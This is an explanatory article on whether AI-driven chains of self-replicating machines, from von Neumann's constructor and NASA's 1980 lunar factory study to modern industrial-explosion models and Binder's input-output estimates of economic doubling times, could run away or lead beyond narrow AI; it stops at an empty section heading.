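# Machines that build machines, down to the nanoscale: would the chain run away, and would it lead beyond narrow AI?

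## What is the scenario, and where did it come from?

The machine-building chain is a hypothetical scenario in which artificial intelligence (AI) improves the tools that make machines, those machines make more and better machines, and the machines get smaller until they can assemble matter molecule by molecule. Today, machine tools cut parts for other machine tools and robots work in factories that produce robots, but people still design the products, run the mines, do much of the fiddly assembly and repair what breaks. In the scenario, AI and the machines it controls take over all of that work.

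The chain has five steps:

1. AI improves the tools of production, such as design software, robot control and the planning of factories.
2. These tools build machines with less and less human labour, and in the end with none.
3. The machines build more machines, and better ones.
4. Each generation of machines may be smaller than the one before.
5. The last generation works at the scale of molecules and bonds atoms in a specified arrangement under programmed control, which is called atomically precise manufacturing.

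The scenario requires a self-replicating system, which is a set of machines that together can make everything another such set needs, including furnaces, chip plants, power supplies and trucks. No single robot has to be able to make another by itself. Shrinking is also optional, because an industry could double many times with machines of ordinary size.

### Copying, improvement and miniaturisation

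Accounts of the scenario often treat three different processes as one. One of these is copying, which produces more machines. If a complex of factories can build another in two years, and every complex keeps doing so, there will be thirty-two after ten years. But the newest will be no better than the oldest, and doubling the number will still take two years.

Improvement means better machines, and it doesn't require machines to copy themselves. Chipmakers have produced better chips for decades in plants that people build. But improvement does require new designs, which somebody or something has to find. Miniaturisation means smaller machines, and it doesn't require copying either. A wristwatch is much smaller than a church clock, but it can't make another watch.

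The processes can help one another, since a better design may take less time to copy and a smaller machine may work faster, but evidence for one is not evidence for the others. Moving single atoms in a laboratory provides no evidence about copying, and a 3D printer that prints many of its own plastic parts provides very little about improvement. The distinction also helps in reading the older texts, because each deals with a different part of the chain.

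### The four older ideas

The theory of copying comes from the mathematician John von Neumann, who presented it in five lectures at the University of Illinois in 1949. His account was published after his death as *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966). An ordinary machine is simpler than the factory that makes it, which suggests that in a line of machines making machines, each would be simpler than its maker. Von Neumann was puzzled that living things reproduce without this loss and have become more complex over time. As *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* explains, he was looking for a threshold of complexity above which a machine could reproduce with no outside control and possibly become more complex as well. His answer was a constructor that works from a stored description of itself and passes on a copy of that description.

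Von Neumann regarded the growth of crystals, which repeat their own pattern, as a trivial kind of self-reproduction. According to *From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines, he wanted machines that also had "the ability to undergo inheritable mutations", and he valued reproduction and evolution as a means of getting complex automata that could solve real problems. So improvement was part of the idea from the start, but it depended on offspring inheriting chance changes to the machine's description that turned out to be useful. An engineer who understands the machine can search for better designs much more directly, and in the present scenario AI does the engineer's job.

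The best-known account of miniaturisation is a talk that the physicist Richard Feynman gave in 1959, *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom* (Feynman, 1960). He based his proposal on the remote-controlled hands that workers in nuclear plants used to handle radioactive material. The operator moves levers, and motors make mechanical hands repeat the movement somewhere else. Feynman proposed that skilled machinists build such hands at a quarter of the usual size. The operator would use them to make a quarter-size lathe and tools, and use those to make a second set of hands, a quarter the size of the first, or one-sixteenth of the usual size. The operator would then connect the levers directly to the second set and repeat the process to make still smaller ones.

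Six steps of this kind reduce the scale 4,096 times, which is close to the factor of 4,000 that Feynman worked out for a car. If the parts of a full-sized car must be accurate to four ten-thousandths of an inch, and the corresponding error in the tiny car is ten atoms wide, the car can shrink about 4,000 times, to roughly a millimetre long.

The obvious problem is that the machines lose precision as they get smaller. Feynman gave the example of a pantograph, a linkage that repeats a movement at reduced scale. If a pantograph made a smaller pantograph, which made a smaller one again, the looseness in the joints would grow relative to the movement until the last device shook too much to do anything. He proposed stopping at every level to restore the lost precision with methods that machinists already knew. They can grind a screw against reversible nuts until its thread is regular, and they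 can rub three rough plates together in pairs until all three are flatter than any of them was at first. These methods matter to the idea because they produce accuracy without a more accurate tool to copy. Feynman called the work "a very long and very difficult program".

Feynman also proposed copying the hands. The operator would make ten sets at the first step, all connected to the same levers, and each set would make ten more at the next, giving a hundred sets at one-sixteenth scale and a million after six steps. Space and materials would not be an obstacle, because by his estimate even a billion lathes at 1/4,000 scale would contain less than 2 per cent of the material in one full-sized lathe.

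Each step of Feynman's cascade of hands multiplies the number of machines by ten but divides the volume of each machine by 64, so the total volume of machinery falls more than sixfold each time. An industry would grow out of this only if the small machines went on making more machines of their own size, and the cascade has no such step. The machines also need no intelligence, since one person moves the levers and all the hands follow, although Feynman did imagine fully automatic factories of tiny lathes at the end of the process.

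Feynman treated arranging single atoms as a separate and final question. He saw nothing in the principles of physics against it, so long as the arrangement is chemically stable. But a lathe with an error of ten atoms cannot place single atoms, so the hands alone do not reach the molecular end of the chain. People often call the talk the origin of nanotechnology, but there is some doubt about its historical importance, and Toumey (2008) examines how much influence it had in *Reading Feynman Into Nanotechnology*. The talk came before the invention of the scanning tunnelling microscope, which images and can alter single atoms, but that does not show that the talk led to the invention.

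The idea of a machine that improves its own successors comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Muehlhauser (2012) traces the idea to a 1959 paper by Good, and notes that Alan Turing said in 1951 that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip people.

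Good's definition requires superiority in every intellectual activity, but the step that produces the explosion uses only skill in designing machines. The argument would also apply to a system that had this skill and lacked most others, if such a system is possible. It may not be, since good design may draw on a great deal of other knowledge. The argument also doesn't establish how fast the explosion would happen. The gains could shrink if each improvement is harder to find than the last, and a design for a physical machine is of no use until somebody builds it.

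Twenty years later the engineer K. Eric Drexler brought copying and molecular scale together. In *Engines Of Creation* (1986), he contrasted "bulk technology", which handles atoms in large groups even when it makes microchips, with a "molecular technology" that would handle them one by one. His route differs from Feynman's because it starts with molecules and doesn't need a series of ever smaller hands. Cells already contain ribosomes, molecular machines that build proteins according to instructions on a strand of RNA, and Drexler took these as proof that programmable machines of molecular size can exist. He also pointed to existing gene-synthesis machines, which assembled chosen DNA sequences from parts a hundred million times smaller than the machine. Engineers would first learn to design proteins, then use proteins as motors and bearings, and from these build arms that could handle single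 molecules. If this route works, step 5 can be reached without the gradual shrinking in step 4, though shrinking remains another way to get there.

The book also described "replicating assemblers", molecular devices that would build products and more devices like themselves. In a later edition, Drexler wrote that a misreading of this description had started a public misconception, and that the reaction made molecular manufacturing taboo in the United States for a decade.

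### The scenario in its present form

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Davidson and Hadshar, arranges most of these pieces in a sequence. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. In the note, an industrial explosion is very fast growth of physical production once machines do all the work of making machines. The note divides this process into three stages.

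In the first stage, AI directs human workers, which requires no new robots. Workers wear phones or other sensors so that AI can follow what they do and advise each of them in real time. AI also plans the work of whole factories. Forethought estimates that physical output could rise about tenfold: roughly a factor of two from better workers, three from better-run firms, and two from people who move into manual work because AI has taken over their desk jobs. The product is twelve, which Forethought rounds down. The threefold gain for firms looks like the weakest estimate. It is based on the gap between average firms and the best ones, and some of that gap may be due to equipment or markets, which advice wouldn't change. The overall gain happens only once, because people can only work so efficiently.

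Fully autonomous robot factories come next. AI-directed machines take over physical work from people one task at a time until they can do all of it, including making more such machines. Davidson and Hadshar picture these machines reproducing only as a group, spread across many factories and making parts for machines that make parts for other machines, rather than each robot copying itself. Many early robots may be human-shaped because most existing equipment suits human workers, but later designs would not be limited to that shape.

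Nanotechnology is the last stage. At some point large machines cannot build large objects any faster. Smaller objects take less time to build, just as bacteria multiply faster than bigger organisms, so the owners of an automated industry have a reason to keep making its machines smaller. But Forethought acknowledges that AI might develop advanced nanotechnology earlier, before any large industry of robots exists.

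In this account, the industrial explosion starts after an intelligence explosion has begun and goes more slowly, partly because data on desk work is plentiful while data on physical work is expensive to collect. Developers can also run millions of copies of a powerful AI system once they have trained it, whereas even a perfect humanoid robot would take years to produce in the millions. Industry would in turn supply the AI with more energy and computing hardware, so each explosion would speed up the other. Davidson and Hadshar call their work a "rough research note" and say they have limited confidence in its methods and conclusions. The three stages are best read as a plausible order of events, and each still needs its own evidence.

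The note starts from the moment when AI can automate human labour, so it assumes very capable AI before the first factory changes. It does not examine whether more limited AI would be enough.

### What "beyond narrow AI" can mean

Narrow AI is a system competent at one task or a bounded family of tasks, such as playing chess or predicting how a protein chain folds. General AI is a system that can do, or learn to do, the range of cognitive work that people do. A chess program that can beat every human player is still narrow if it can't do other kinds of work, such as planning a delivery route. Many real systems fall between narrow and general, and a group of narrow systems may cover a wide field that no member covers alone. Drexler (2018) argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* that ideas about advanced AI should take account of the varied systems people have built, some of which already outperform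 human thinking at certain tasks.

To say that the chain leads "beyond narrow AI" could therefore be a claim about any of three thresholds:

- Broad competence: a single system handles many unrelated kinds of task, perhaps none of them very well.
- Human-level competence across cognitive work: a system does whatever people do with their minds at least as well as capable people do it.
- Superintelligence: a system far surpasses the best human minds in practically every field, as Good's ultraintelligent machine would.

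A system can pass the test of breadth for years without passing the test of human-level work. The older ideas also assume different levels of AI. Feynman's hands need none, the robot factories of 2025 require nearly human-level competence, and Good's argument starts with a superintelligence that already exists.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the writer Vernor Vinge held that superhuman intellect was the essence of the change he foresaw, and that without it accelerating technology would bring only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". A planet full of self-replicating factories run by narrow programs would be such a glut, because building machines quickly is not itself a form of intelligence.

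The scenario raises two questions. The first is whether the chain would run away, meaning that each doubling of the stock of machines would take less time than the last. Doubling at a constant rate, however fast, would not count. The second is whether the chain would need general AI to run, or would produce it by running.

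## What does a machine need in order to build a copy of itself?

To copy itself without human help, a machine needs a means of building, a description of what to build, and a supply of parts, materials and energy. Von Neumann worked out in the 1940s how the machine has to use the description. The supply is an engineering problem, and so far a complete solution exists only in living cells.

### Von Neumann's design

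Von Neumann, in *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, a lecture he gave in 1948, a year before the lectures at Illinois, divided the work of reproduction between separate parts of a machine. The biologist Sydney Brenner goes through the design in an interview published by Web of Stories. It has three working parts:

- The constructor, A, follows a description and builds whatever machine it describes.
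- The copier, B, duplicates a description without acting on it.
- The controller, C, switches the other two on in the right order.

The description is a tape of instructions. If φ(X) stands for a description of machine X, then the constructor supplied with φ(X) will build X. For the whole machine to reproduce, it needs the tape φ(A+B+C), which describes the three working parts but does not describe the tape. Reproduction then goes as follows:

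1. The controller gives the tape to the constructor, which builds a new A, B and C.
2. The controller gives the same tape to the copier, which makes a second tape.
3. The controller puts the second tape into the new machine and sets it going.

There are now two complete machines, each with its own φ(A+B+C).

The tape has to be used twice because the constructor alone would produce a machine with no tape, which could not reproduce. As *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* puts it, the description cannot describe itself and so must also be copied. Adding a description of the tape to the tape would make the tape longer, so the description would be out of date, and correcting it would lengthen the tape again. The instructions would have to read φ(A+B+C+φ(A+B+C+φ(…))) and would never end. The copier avoids this regress because it can duplicate a tape without a description of it, much as a photocopier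 can duplicate the plans for a photocopier.

Von Neumann compared the instructions to a gene, and the copier's work to the fundamental act of reproduction, as quoted in History of Information's *John von Neumann Compares the Functions of Genes to Self-Reproducing Automata*. Cells use their DNA in both ways, reading it to make proteins, which do most of the cell's building, and copying it for the next generation.

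There are other ways to escape the regress besides von Neumann's design. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the report of a NASA summer study, describes several that later researchers devised. In one, a machine inspects an inactive machine of the same kind and builds a copy of it. In another, a machine starts with a description of most of itself and infers the missing part from how that part behaves. A machine therefore doesn't strictly need a full description of itself at the outset.

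### What the proof leaves out

Von Neumann first imagined a machine floating in a sea of spare parts. It picks up a part, checks whether it is the one specified on its instruction tape, throws it back if not, and joins the right parts together. He described this version only informally, and for a rigorous proof he moved to an imaginary grid of squares. Each square is in one of 29 possible states, and its next state depends on its present state and those of its four neighbours. A machine in this grid is a pattern of squares. Von Neumann showed that one such pattern could build any pattern of inactive squares, including a copy of itself, which it would then switch on.

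The design is large, even for software. Umberto Pesavento and Renato Nobili published the first full implementation of it in 1995, using a slightly modified grid in which each square can be in one of 32 states. The body of their machine occupies 6,329 squares, its tape is 145,315 squares long, and it takes about 63 billion steps to make one copy.

The proof shows that self-replication involves no logical contradiction. It also shows that machines aren't limited to making machines simpler than themselves. If the tape describes A, B and C plus another machine D, however complicated, the same constructor will build all four, the copier will duplicate the longer tape, and the offspring will be able to pass D on as well. So complexity can stay the same or rise from one generation to the next. But the proof doesn't cover where a useful D would come from.

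It also leaves out materials and energy. Building in the grid means changing the state of a square, so the machine doesn't have to dig ore, move anything heavy or burn fuel. In the sea of parts, the machine gets complicated components ready-made.

Another gap is error handling. A real factory would face worn tools and broken parts every day, but Freitas and Gilbreath note that the grid machine is highly sensitive to faulty signals. It can't read the state of an arbitrary square, so it can't inspect or repair another machine, and it can work only on the assumption that the ground it builds on is blank. Von Neumann planned a further version that involved chance, possibly to deal with unreliable components, but he left no finished work on it.

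Von Neumann also pointed out that replication becomes trivial if the parts are complicated enough. The NASA team's example was a robot that only has to insert a fuse into an identical robot. The first robot has, in a sense, made a second one, but somebody else did nearly all of the work. So how impressive replication is depends on what the machine was given.

### Closure

Closure is the share of its own needs that a system can supply for itself. It applies to four things:

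- Parts: the system can make every component it contains, including the components of the machines that make components.
- Materials: it can obtain every metal, chemical and other substance from its surroundings.
- Energy: it can generate enough power, in the right form, to run and to build.
- Information: it can control all the work, including repairs, without instructions from outside.

*Are self replicating machines feasible* describes near-total closure as the most critical issue for self-replication, and notes that the factory must make its components and all the tools for making them. The system must also make enough of each item, quickly enough to finish the copy on time.

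Full closure is hard to reach because filling one gap can open others. A factory that can't make ball bearings could add a machine for grinding them, but that machine may contain a special motor, and the motor may need a kind of wire that the factory can't draw. For this to stop, according to Freitas and Gilbreath, each part must add, on average, fewer than one new part to the system. For example, if a factory starts with 1,000 kinds of part and each kind requires half a new kind on average, the total will be 1,000 + 500 + 250 and so on, or 2,000. With an average of 0.9 the total is 10,000, and with an average of one it never stops growing.

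The world's industry shows that a finite set of machines can build a copy of itself with people operating it, since all existing machines come from other machines. But that set is enormous, and the NASA study left open how small a self-sufficient one could be.

A high degree of closure can also be misleading, because growth still depends on the supply of parts the factory can't make. Suppose that a 100-tonne factory can make 95 per cent of a copy of itself in a year and imports the other five tonnes as chips and bearings, and that outside suppliers can deliver a total of 50 tonnes of these a year. The imports are enough for the number of factories to double every year for four years, from one to sixteen. Building sixteen more in the fifth year would take 80 tonnes of imports, so the factories can build only ten, and they can add only ten a year after that. By the end of the tenth year there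 are 76 factories, compared with 1,024 if the doubling had continued.

Raising closure to 99 per cent would allow fifty new factories a year, which would only delay the limit. If the supply of imports grew by 3 per cent a year, the number of factories would eventually grow by about 3 per cent a year too, however quickly they could make everything else. Bringing the chip plant and the bearing works into the system would remove this limit, but each copy would then have to include a chip plant, which may take longer to build than the rest of the factory.

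### NASA's lunar factory

The NASA study team met in the summer of 1980 at the University of Santa Clara and tried to turn these ideas into a design. They proposed landing a 100-tonne "seed" factory on the Moon. Robots would melt lunar soil into a floor of basalt slabs and dig more soil from a pit around the edge. One section of the factory would extract chemical elements from the soil, another would form them into parts, and a third would assemble the parts into machines. A roof of solar cells would provide about 1.7 megawatts of power. The seed would be 120 metres across.

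The seed mass and the replication time were both assumptions. The team chose 100 tonnes partly because four Apollo missions could have carried roughly that much to the Moon, and took one year as a trial value for the time the seed would need to produce its own mass. They then estimated that the equipment needed to do this would have a total mass of 63 to 146 tonnes. The two assumptions are therefore consistent, but the estimates are very loose. For instance, the estimated power needed for chemical processing ranged from 0.38 to 11 megawatts.

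That year is also a working year. The study's growth table counts each working year as two calendar years, presumably because a solar-powered factory would stand idle during the long lunar night, so the doubling time is two calendar years. The study also says that output could reach about a million tonnes a year "in just 10 years". These are again working years, and the figure requires all the factories to cooperate on each new one. If each factory builds only its own copy, the table gives 51,200 tonnes a year after the same 10 years.

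Other assumptions gave a much faster result. The Space Studies Institute's *1980 Solar Power Satellite Program Review* (1980) describes a workshop's plan for a 37-tonne lunar installation. In 90 days, its machine shop would make another machine shop, processing plant and mass driver (an electromagnetic launcher). The plan relied on earlier work suggesting that a chemical plant could process at least 40 times its own mass in a year. Neither group had built a working system to check its figure.

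The NASA team studied materials in the most detail. According to *LMF Chemical Processing Sector*, an appendix to the study, a lunar factory that extracted all 84 elements in common industrial use would take 100 to 1,000 years to copy itself, because some of them are extremely rare in lunar soil. The team therefore looked for a design that needed fewer elements. They listed the essential materials, added whatever chemicals were needed to produce them, and repeated the process until there was nothing new to add.

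The list grows because producing one material can require others. The factory needs boron for its electronics, for example. Extracting boron takes sulphuric acid, recycling the acid's sulphur takes calcium chloride, and purifying the boron takes chlorine. The list stopped growing at 18 elements, 12 minerals or mineral types and 11 other chemicals. This makes closure of materials plausible, but according to the appendix, a rigorous demonstration would require the exact mass of each element in every machine.

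The last few per cent of closure require the most soil. To obtain all of its 18 elements, the factory would have to process 45 kilograms of soil for each kilogram of new factory, or 2,984 kilograms with the mix of 84 elements that American industry uses. But 2 to 14 kilograms would be enough for more than 90 per cent closure with any of the mixes that the team considered. The team suggested that it might be cheaper to stop at 90 to 95 per cent and import the rest from Earth as "vitamin parts", which are light but hard to make, such as microchips, ball bearings and precision instruments.

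Freitas and Gilbreath also cite earlier studies that put attainable closure at 90 to 96 per cent, with the rest imported. But those studies dealt with space factories that made other products, so the figures do not show that a factory could make 96 per cent of a copy of itself.

The case for closure of parts is weaker. *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector*, another appendix, estimates that the seed would contain about a million parts of perhaps a thousand kinds. Most would come from a single casting robot, which would have to prepare a mould every 30 seconds or so all year round. To prove that the factory could make every part, the team would have needed a full parts list, which they judged beyond the scope of the study. They argued instead that plaster casting, laser machining, extrusion and metal vapour deposition could together make most of the common types of part, such as bolts, shafts, springs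 and pipes. The appendix leaves out microchips, which are probably the hardest parts to make.

The study estimated that describing the seed and its site would take about 272 billion bits of memory, or 34 gigabytes, which now fits on a cheap memory card. Software that can run the factory and deal with whatever goes wrong is much harder to write. The team recognised that people on Earth could operate the machines by remote control, in which case the factory would copy its hardware but receive its information from outside. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* compares this to the "broadcast architecture" proposed for molecular assemblers, in which the devices are also sent their instructions. Replication with outside control is easier to achieve, and people can stop it by ending the transmission.

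*Bootstrapping Space Industry* (2017), a later plan, proposes starting with low closure by landing equipment that can't fully copy itself, operating it remotely, and using each generation to make more of the next one's parts. Simple modelling suggested that landing 12 tonnes over about 20 years could be enough to reach full closure. The resulting industry would weigh anywhere from 156 to 40,000 tonnes, so the model evidently depends heavily on its inputs. The approach is still more realistic than landing a complete seed, because engineers could find out what the equipment couldn't make while supplies were still arriving from Earth.

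### What has been built

The NASA team also proposed a series of tests. In Phase A, a robot would assemble a copy of itself from finished parts and subassemblies, load its program into the copy and switch it on. The copy would then have to make another copy, to show that it had inherited the ability. Phase B would add the assembly of other useful products. In Phase C the robot would get only industrial stock such as metal bars and sheets, and in Phase D only soil and ore. The tests get harder because the robot starts with less that is ready-made, and they are a good standard for judging the machines built since.

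RepRap is a 3D printer designed to print parts for more printers. Adrian Bowyer began the project at the University of Bath in 2005. Early models could print roughly half of their own parts, not counting fasteners. The printed parts were plastic. Motors, electronics, metal rods and the plastic itself came from ordinary suppliers, and a person assembled each printer. RepRap therefore does some of the work of Phase C, making parts from raw stock, but doesn't do the assembly that Phase A requires.

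Modular robots do the reverse. At Cornell University in 2005, Victor Zykov, Hod Lipson and colleagues built robots from ten-centimetre cubes that could swivel and hold on to one another with electromagnets. A stack of four cubes assembled another stack of four in about two and a half minutes. But the researchers supplied the cubes complete with motors and processors and placed them within the robot's reach, and the base supplied electricity. This is the kind of assembly in Phase A, with only four parts, each already a small robot.

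In the same year, Saul Griffith, Dan Goldwater and Joseph Jacobson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology came closer to von Neumann's sea of parts by letting electronic tiles drift at random on a cushion of air. A chain of five tiles copied itself by latching on to the right tiles as they bumped into it and rejecting the wrong ones. So the parts did not have to arrive in order, and the system could correct some errors. The researchers still had to supply the tiles, with their electronics and programs already inside.

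In 2025, Philippe Wyder, Lipson and colleagues published work on "robot metabolism", using robots made of bars that can lengthen and shorten and have magnets at their ends. The bars joined into flat shapes and then into a tetrahedron, which picked up another bar and used it as a walking stick to move downhill faster. Such a robot can grow and can replace its parts with those of other robots. But it can't make the bars, each of which comes with its own motors, battery and electronics, so the work is better evidence for growth and repair than for replication.

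Robots also work in factories that make robots. For decades, the Japanese company Fanuc has used its own industrial robots to build more of them. In 2025 two American makers of humanoid robots announced similar plans. Apptronik said that its manufacturing partner, Jabil, would build its robots and also use them in Jabil's plants for simple jobs such as sorting and delivering parts. Figure AI announced a factory for up to 12,000 humanoids a year and said that its own humanoids would help build them. These were still plans, and delivering parts to a production line is not the same as building a robot.

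These factories are closer to an industrial explosion than the laboratory machines are, because they make useful robots in quantity. But they still depend on human workers and on outside suppliers of chips, metals and electricity. Measuring their closure would require counting the work in the whole supply chain, and automating the final production line may change that total very little.

Living cells are the only complete example of self-replication. Some photosynthetic bacteria make all of their own parts, including their ribosomes, using little more than light, water, carbon dioxide and dissolved minerals. They also carry the instructions and repair much of the damage to those instructions. A virus carries instructions but no machinery for following them, so it can reproduce only inside a cell.

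Cells also get their raw materials more easily than a lunar factory would. The materials reach them as separate molecules dissolved in water, whereas the factory would have to dig up rock and separate the elements. Cells prove that full closure is physically possible, but they don't show how to achieve it with steel, motors and microchips.

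## How fast could an automated industry double with today's technology?

If machines did all the work of making machines, industry's growth would depend on how quickly its equipment could produce more equipment. Several researchers have used the prices and output of existing equipment to estimate how long industry would take to double, and most of their estimates fall between a few months and a little over two years. The estimates don't rely on new ways of making steel, chips or electricity, but they make the very large assumption that AI and robots can do every job involved.

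### Two quick estimates

Davidson and Hadshar made two rough calculations in their note on the industrial explosion, and concluded that an automated industry might at first double in about a year. One compares the value of the buildings and equipment in manufacturing with the value that manufacturing adds in a year, meaning the value of its output minus what it spends on materials and services. In official American statistics both amounts are a few trillion dollars, so manufacturing takes a year or somewhat longer to produce the value of its own capital. (The table in the note has billions where it must mean trillions, and it prints both of its ratios upside down.)

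The other calculation is for a single robot. If it costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year, it pays for itself in five months.

Both results are payback times, which differ from doubling times. If a stock of machines produces its own value in a time T, and its owners immediately turn all the output into new machines, the stock grows at a rate of 1/T and doubles in ln 2 × T, or about 0.69 T. Doubling takes less time than payback because the new machines start producing before the old ones have produced their own value. A payback time of one year gives a doubling time of just over eight months, and a payback time of five months gives about three and a half months. Wear slows this growth. If a tenth of the machines wear out every year, a payback time of one year gives a growth rate of 0.9 a year instead of 1, and doubling takes about nine months.

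These calculations are too narrow to describe a whole industry. A robot can't produce anything without a factory, materials and electricity, and the plants that supply these would have to double too. The manufacturing estimate covers more, but it leaves out mines, power stations and railways, which use a lot of capital relative to their output.

### Counting the whole supply chain

In the 1930s, the economist Wassily Leontief developed a way to include the suppliers, called input-output analysis. Government statisticians ask businesses what they buy and from whom, and add up the answers in a table with a row and a column for every industry. One entry might give the amount of electricity that goes into a dollar's worth of aluminium. According to Damon Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Leontief used his tables in 1945 to project US steel needs in 1950 to within a couple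 of percentage points, even though American industry was switching from war production to civilian goods.

Von Neumann, whose self-reproducing constructor also dates from the 1940s, worked out how to calculate the fastest rate at which an economy could expand. Binder, a senior researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, applied this to modern American data in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of online posts. The central equation is:

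(I − A − D)x = gKx

The symbols have the following meanings:

- x is a list of how much of each good the economy produces in a year.
- I is the identity matrix, which leaves x unchanged, so Ix is simply total output.
- A gives the amount of each good that producers use up in making one unit of every other good, such as the ore in a tonne of steel.
- D gives the amount of each good that producers need every year to replace worn-out equipment, again per unit of output.
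- K gives the equipment and buildings that producers must have in place for each unit of yearly output.
- g is the growth rate.

The left-hand side is what remains of the year's output after producers replace the materials they used and the equipment that wore out. The right-hand side is the new equipment they need for every industry to grow at rate g.

A made-up economy with only two goods, machines and steel, shows how this works. Making one machine a year takes one installed machine and one unit of steel, and making that steel takes half an installed machine. An economy with 150 machines can therefore use 100 to make machines and 50 to make steel, producing 100 new machines a year. If 10 per cent of the original 150 wear out, 15 of the new ones are replacements and 85 are additions, so g is 85/150, or 0.57 a year. The doubling time is ln 2/0.57, which is 1.2 years. Ignoring the steel would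 give a doubling time of nine months.

Growth also depends on how the machines are divided between industries. If the same economy used 75 machines to make machines and 75 to make steel, it would have more steel than it needed but would make only 75 machines a year, and would grow at a rate of 0.4 a year. With 120 making machines and 30 making steel, it would have enough steel for only 60 new machines a year, and the rate would drop to 0.3.

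In a real economy with hundreds of goods, a faster growth rate requires more new equipment every year, while the output available to provide it stays the same. Above a certain value of g, called the Von Neumann growth rate, no mix of goods is sufficient. The Perron-Frobenius theorem shows that when all the industries depend on one another, exactly one mix can grow steadily at this rate. The equation's other solutions would require negative amounts of some goods. An economy with a different mix can expand one industry faster, but only until it runs short of something else.

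### The result for present methods

Binder used the American tables for 2017, which cover about 400 industries. He kept every industry's production methods as they were that year, except that robots and computers replace the workers. He then calculated the growth rate for several operating schedules. In "emergency" operation, all plants run around the clock, all week, as in wartime, but still stop for maintenance and cooling. At the theoretical maximum, they never stop. He expects an automated economy to fall somewhere between these two.

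The table gives yearly growth rates, with doubling times in brackets. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumption added | Emergency operation | No stops at all |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 0.85 (10 months) | 1.38 (6 months) |
| Robots and computers have a cost | 0.79 (11 months) | 1.26 (7 months) |
| Mining and fossil fuels need twice the capital | 0.70 (12 months) | 1.20 (7 months) |
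| New equipment and buildings take time to come into use | 0.59 (14 months) | 0.95 (9 months) |
| People consume part of the output | 0.32 (26 months) | 0.57 (15 months) |

If the economy reinvests everything, the fastest steady growth with present methods is between 0.59 and 0.95 a year, compounded continuously. At 0.59, the economy would be about 80 per cent larger after a year. Binder found comparable rates for other industrial countries, so the result isn't peculiar to the United States.

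Building robots is only a small part of doubling an automated economy. Binder assumes that a humanoid robot body costs $30,000 and does work worth $30 an hour around the clock, or about $260,000 a year. The robot pays for itself in six weeks, much faster than in Davidson and Hadshar's example, yet the economy still takes about a year to double. This is because robot manufacturing is only 1.4 per cent of output in the fastest-growing mix, while construction is almost 20 per cent and machinery, which is about 1 per cent of American output today, is 17 per cent.

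The cost of replacing workers would matter more if it were much higher than Binder assumes. If robots were ten times as expensive and replacing each worker took ten times as much computing, the growth rate in emergency operation would drop from 0.79 to 0.46, and doubling would take a year and a half. Binder writes in his later article that a tenfold increase in these costs would not affect growth significantly, but his own figures show a drop of about two-fifths.

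The computing cost is also very uncertain because it comes from an estimate of how much computing would match a human brain, and plausible estimates span a factor of 10,000. Testing a tenfold change covers only a small part of this range. But the cost of running AI at a given level of ability has been falling quickly, so a high initial cost might not last.

### Mines and power stations

Rapid growth would force miners to use poorer ores. Binder estimates that copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines would need two to three times as much capital per tonne of metal over the first several doublings, and iron mines about one and a half times as much. These increases would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02 a year, because metal mining needs little capital compared with the rest of the economy. Manufacturers could also replace some scarcer metals, for instance by using aluminium instead of copper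 in many cables.

Oil is a more serious constraint. Companies have already extracted roughly half of all recoverable oil, and building enough capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the rest. If oil and gas extraction needed five times as much capital, the growth rate in emergency operation would fall from 0.79 to 0.58. Coal would last much longer, but burning it on that scale would be disastrous for the climate.

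An economy that stopped using fossil fuels would grow more slowly with present equipment. Binder gets a growth rate of 0.50 if nuclear plants supply all the energy and 0.45 if solar panels with four hours of battery storage do, using the costs he expects in 2030. Both rates correspond to a doubling time of about a year and a half. Four hours of storage wouldn't get a solar grid through the night, so a workable solar economy would need more batteries and grow even more slowly.

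This affects the headline range of 0.59 to 0.95 a year. In the table, Binder allows for poorer ores and the switch away from fossil fuels by doubling the capital that mining needs, which gives a rate of 0.70 in emergency operation. But when he models the replacement of the power supply explicitly, he gets 0.45 to 0.50. The headline figures therefore seem to describe an economy that still burns a lot of fossil fuel. With full electrification and the same construction delays, the rate in emergency operation would probably be around 0.4, or a doubling time of somewhat under two years.

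### Construction delays and chips

Equipment produces nothing until the building that houses it is finished. A two-year delay is a modest loss in an economy that grows by 5 per cent a year, but in one that doubles every ten months it means missing more than two doublings.

Suppose an economy would grow at a rate r with no delay, but each new piece of equipment can't be used until a time L after it is made. If the economy actually grows at a rate g, the equipment that starts work today was made when the economy was smaller by a factor of e^(−gL), so g = r e^(−gL). If r is 1 per year and the delay is six months, g is 0.70 and the doubling time rises from eight months to twelve. Making the equipment twice as productive, so that r is 2, would raise g only to 1.13, because the same delay reduces growth by a larger proportion when r is higher.

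In the table, Binder assumes an average delay of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. Because builders use materials gradually, the average delay is about half the construction time, so six months corresponds to a building that takes a year to complete. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. If the average delay for buildings were two years, the rate in emergency operation would fall from 0.79 to 0.49, even with no delay for equipment.

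Chip production may be the hardest case. A plant for the most advanced chips takes years to build and equip, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the lithography machines that print the finest patterns. If chip output had to double every year and a plant took three years to complete, seven plants would have to be under construction for every one in operation.

Binder argues that chips account for a small share of the capital the economy needs, so it could afford to start building many plants early. That deals with the cost, but it doesn't show that the suppliers of specialised machines could expand at the same rate. Input-output tables are poor evidence on this because they combine all of an industry's products, so a plentiful supply of ordinary chips could hide a shortage of advanced ones. Binder acknowledges that he may have missed a bottleneck of this kind. Ordinary chips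 would be enough to control most motors and machine tools, but the computers that run the AI would need better ones. A shortage would probably do the most harm in the first few doublings, before the suppliers had grown.

### Would anybody want so much output?

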